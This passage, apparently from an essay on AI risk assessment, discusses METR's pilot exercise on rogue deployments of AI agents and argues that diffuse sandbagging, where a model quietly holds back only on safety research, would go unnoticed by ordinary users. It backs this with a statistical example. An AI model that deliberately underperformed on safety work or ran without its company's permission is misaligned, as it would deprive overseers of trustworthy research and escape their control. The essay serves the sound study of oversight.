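METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed a different risk, rogue deployments, in which AI agents inside a company operate without its permission. A rogue deployment is an event that investigators can find and confirm, but diffuse underperformance is not, so a company could pass this kind of assessment without knowing whether its AI research was as good as it should be.

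OpenAI concedes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The Indian Express reports that the company is working towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. If it succeeds, it will need better evidence than an absence of observed failures. Test scores will show some of the progress in deep learning, but much of the alignment work will depend on judgements that can't be checked against known answers.

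### Whether users would notice

A developer can reply that its models have a huge number of independent users, who would notice if quality fell. Assessors already give public use some weight. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and its May review both relied partly on public use for Opus 4.6.

The reply is convincing if quality falls a lot. Suppose each user gives 20 tasks to an old model and 20 similar ones to its replacement, and scores every result from 1 to 6, with the standard deviation of 1.5 points used earlier. If the new model is 1.5 points worse, about 999 users in 1,000 will see a lower average. Almost all of them would complain, and the fall would be clear without statistics.

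If the new model is only 0.3 points worse, about 74% of users will see a lower average and 26% will see a higher one. With no change, the split would be 50–50. A company that collected careful scores from 1,000 users could easily detect that difference, but ordinary users don't keep scores or repeat their old tasks. They would disagree about whether the model had declined, as people often do when nothing has changed.

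Users compare a new model with its predecessor, not with the new model's full ability, so they may not complain if a more able model puts in less effort. They also share some of other judges' biases, so confident prose could hide a fall in substance from most of them. They gain experience with a model only after its release. Anthropic left most evidence from public use out of its 2025 report for a similar reason, because it wanted an argument it could also apply to later models.

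The more basic problem is that diffuse sandbagging, as Anthropic defines it, affects safety research. A model that held back only there would still work at full capability on customers' software, spreadsheets and legal documents. Millions of users could be rightly satisfied with that work, but their satisfaction wouldn't show whether the model's safety research was good. Outside safety researchers might notice, but they have no better baseline than the developer does. The developer's own researchers would have the most relevant experience, and the staff surveys already collect their impressions.
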